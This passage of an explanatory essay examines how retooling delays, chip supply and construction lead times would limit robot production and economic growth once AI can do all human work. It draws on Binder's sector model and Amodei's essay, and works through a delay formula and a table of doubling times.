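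Binder replies that the people whose work AI takes over can move to the remaining tasks. If humans still have to do one task in 20, all the workers can do that task, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more of them. Binder expects that engineers will probably have automated the last task by then.

Extra workers would help with some retooling tasks more than others. Redundant office workers could learn within weeks to assemble robots, but they would need years to become good at polishing dies, unless AI guidance greatly shortened the training. Adding people also can't make an 83-day life test finish in 40 days.

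But a long test delays an industry without limiting how large it becomes. A hundred companies can run their 83-day tests at the same time, and a company can test its next design while it builds the current one. The sceptics therefore have better reason to doubt that one plant could convert in a few weeks than to doubt that the robot industry could eventually grow very fast.

Computer chips could be a longer-lasting bottleneck. In the discussion of the first post in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a critic argues that chipmaking is so complex, and its lead times so long, that money may not be enough to expand it quickly. On this view, chips might not limit the first doubling of the economy but could limit the fourth. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to make, even in a finished factory.

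Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepted in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that intelligence faces such limits, among them slow experiments, missing data, physical laws and rules made by people. But he argued that intelligence can overcome many of them over time, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment. He forecast 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up.

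Manufacturers have already found ways to shorten retooling. BMW replaced a four-week collision check with a three-day simulation, and BYD built its own mask machines instead of waiting for a supplier. A superintelligence would probably find many more. But a new method needs its own trials, as BMW's battery plant did, and these take time during the first project that uses it. Amodei's argument therefore gives more reason to expect a very fast tenth conversion than a very fast first one. *AI 2027* depends on its first conversions being very fast.

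### How much retooling time matters

Binder's model shows how construction delays would affect the whole economy. The second post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* divides the American economy into 71 sectors and lets an ideal planner decide which to expand. It assumes that robots and AI replace all workers, but that every industry keeps its present methods and people consume as much as they do now. The model tracks energy output because every industry needs energy, and energy is the slowest to grow of the most important sectors.

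If all equipment runs day and night and every new factory works as soon as the planner pays for it, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. Binder then adds a delay between paying for a factory and using it. If the delay is half a year for buildings and just over a month for equipment, it averages 0.3 to 0.5 years, and the first doubling takes about 4 years. If the average delay is a full year, the first doubling takes 5.6 years.

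These delays already assume very fast construction. According to Binder, the best large industrial projects take about six months from groundbreaking to operation, while most factories take one to two years. Cutting the average delay from a year to six months shortens the first doubling from 5.6 years to 4.1, making it about 1.4 times as fast.

The third post gives a simple formula that explains why the gain is so small. If g₀ is the growth rate without a delay and g the rate with one, then

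g = g₀ × e^(−g × delay)

The next table applies this to the worked schedule, as if a plant made nothing until it reached its planned rate. That exaggerates the effect, because a plant makes some robots while it ramps up.

| Time to bring new capacity to its planned rate | Doubling time if it would otherwise be 12 months | Doubling time if it would otherwise be 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months |
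| 7.2 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 33 months | 28 months | 20 months |

Completing each project 4.6 times as fast makes growth only 1.7 times as fast in the first case and twice as fast in the second. Factories need the rest of the doubling time to produce enough machines and materials to build the next factories. Faster projects therefore matter more in an economy that could already grow quickly.

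Binder also tested how much the planner could gain by reusing existing buildings and equipment. Even if it could recover an unrealistically large share of their value, energy output would double only a few months sooner. Most factories are already making things people need. Most of the property that a fast-growing economy wouldn't need is housing, shops, offices and hospitals, which are of little use for making machines.

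Todd expects the build-up to take much longer without car plants. If output started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled annually, it would take about 17 years to reach a billion a year. This seems to contradict Binder's result, but Todd is counting robots and Binder is measuring energy. A few dozen converted car plants could provide most of the world's robots and still be a tiny part of the economy. In Binder's model, making robots is not a serious constraint compared with producing energy and raw materials, and there are more than 20 million robots after about four years.

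The model also treats reuse as salvage, in which the planner recovers part of a building's or machine's value and spends it elsewhere. A real conversion keeps things that have little resale value, such as a trained workforce, a power connection and a permit. These might save a robot maker many months in the first year, which a model of all 71 sectors could easily omit.

Another omission is the time orders spend in a queue. The third post, which sets a separate delay for each industry, counts only manufacturing time. A power transformer takes about three months to build, but American buyers waited about 29 months for one in 2025. The same post assumes that AI removes all regulatory delays and makes commissioning in heavy industry about three times as fast. Because these are assumptions, the model's results can't be evidence that AI could do either.

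Some of Binder's other simplifications may make the model underestimate the speed of growth. It starts from today's economy, though companies will probably have built many more robots and chip factories before AI can do all human work. It also keeps today's production methods, but Binder estimates in the third post that methods suited to cheap robot labour could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

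A delay can still matter a great deal to competing countries or companies. Binder notes that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. The fastest worked schedule is 26 months shorter than the ordinary one. If one country converted its plants on the fastest schedule and another on the ordinary schedule, and output then doubled every year in both, the first would be making more than four times as many robots.
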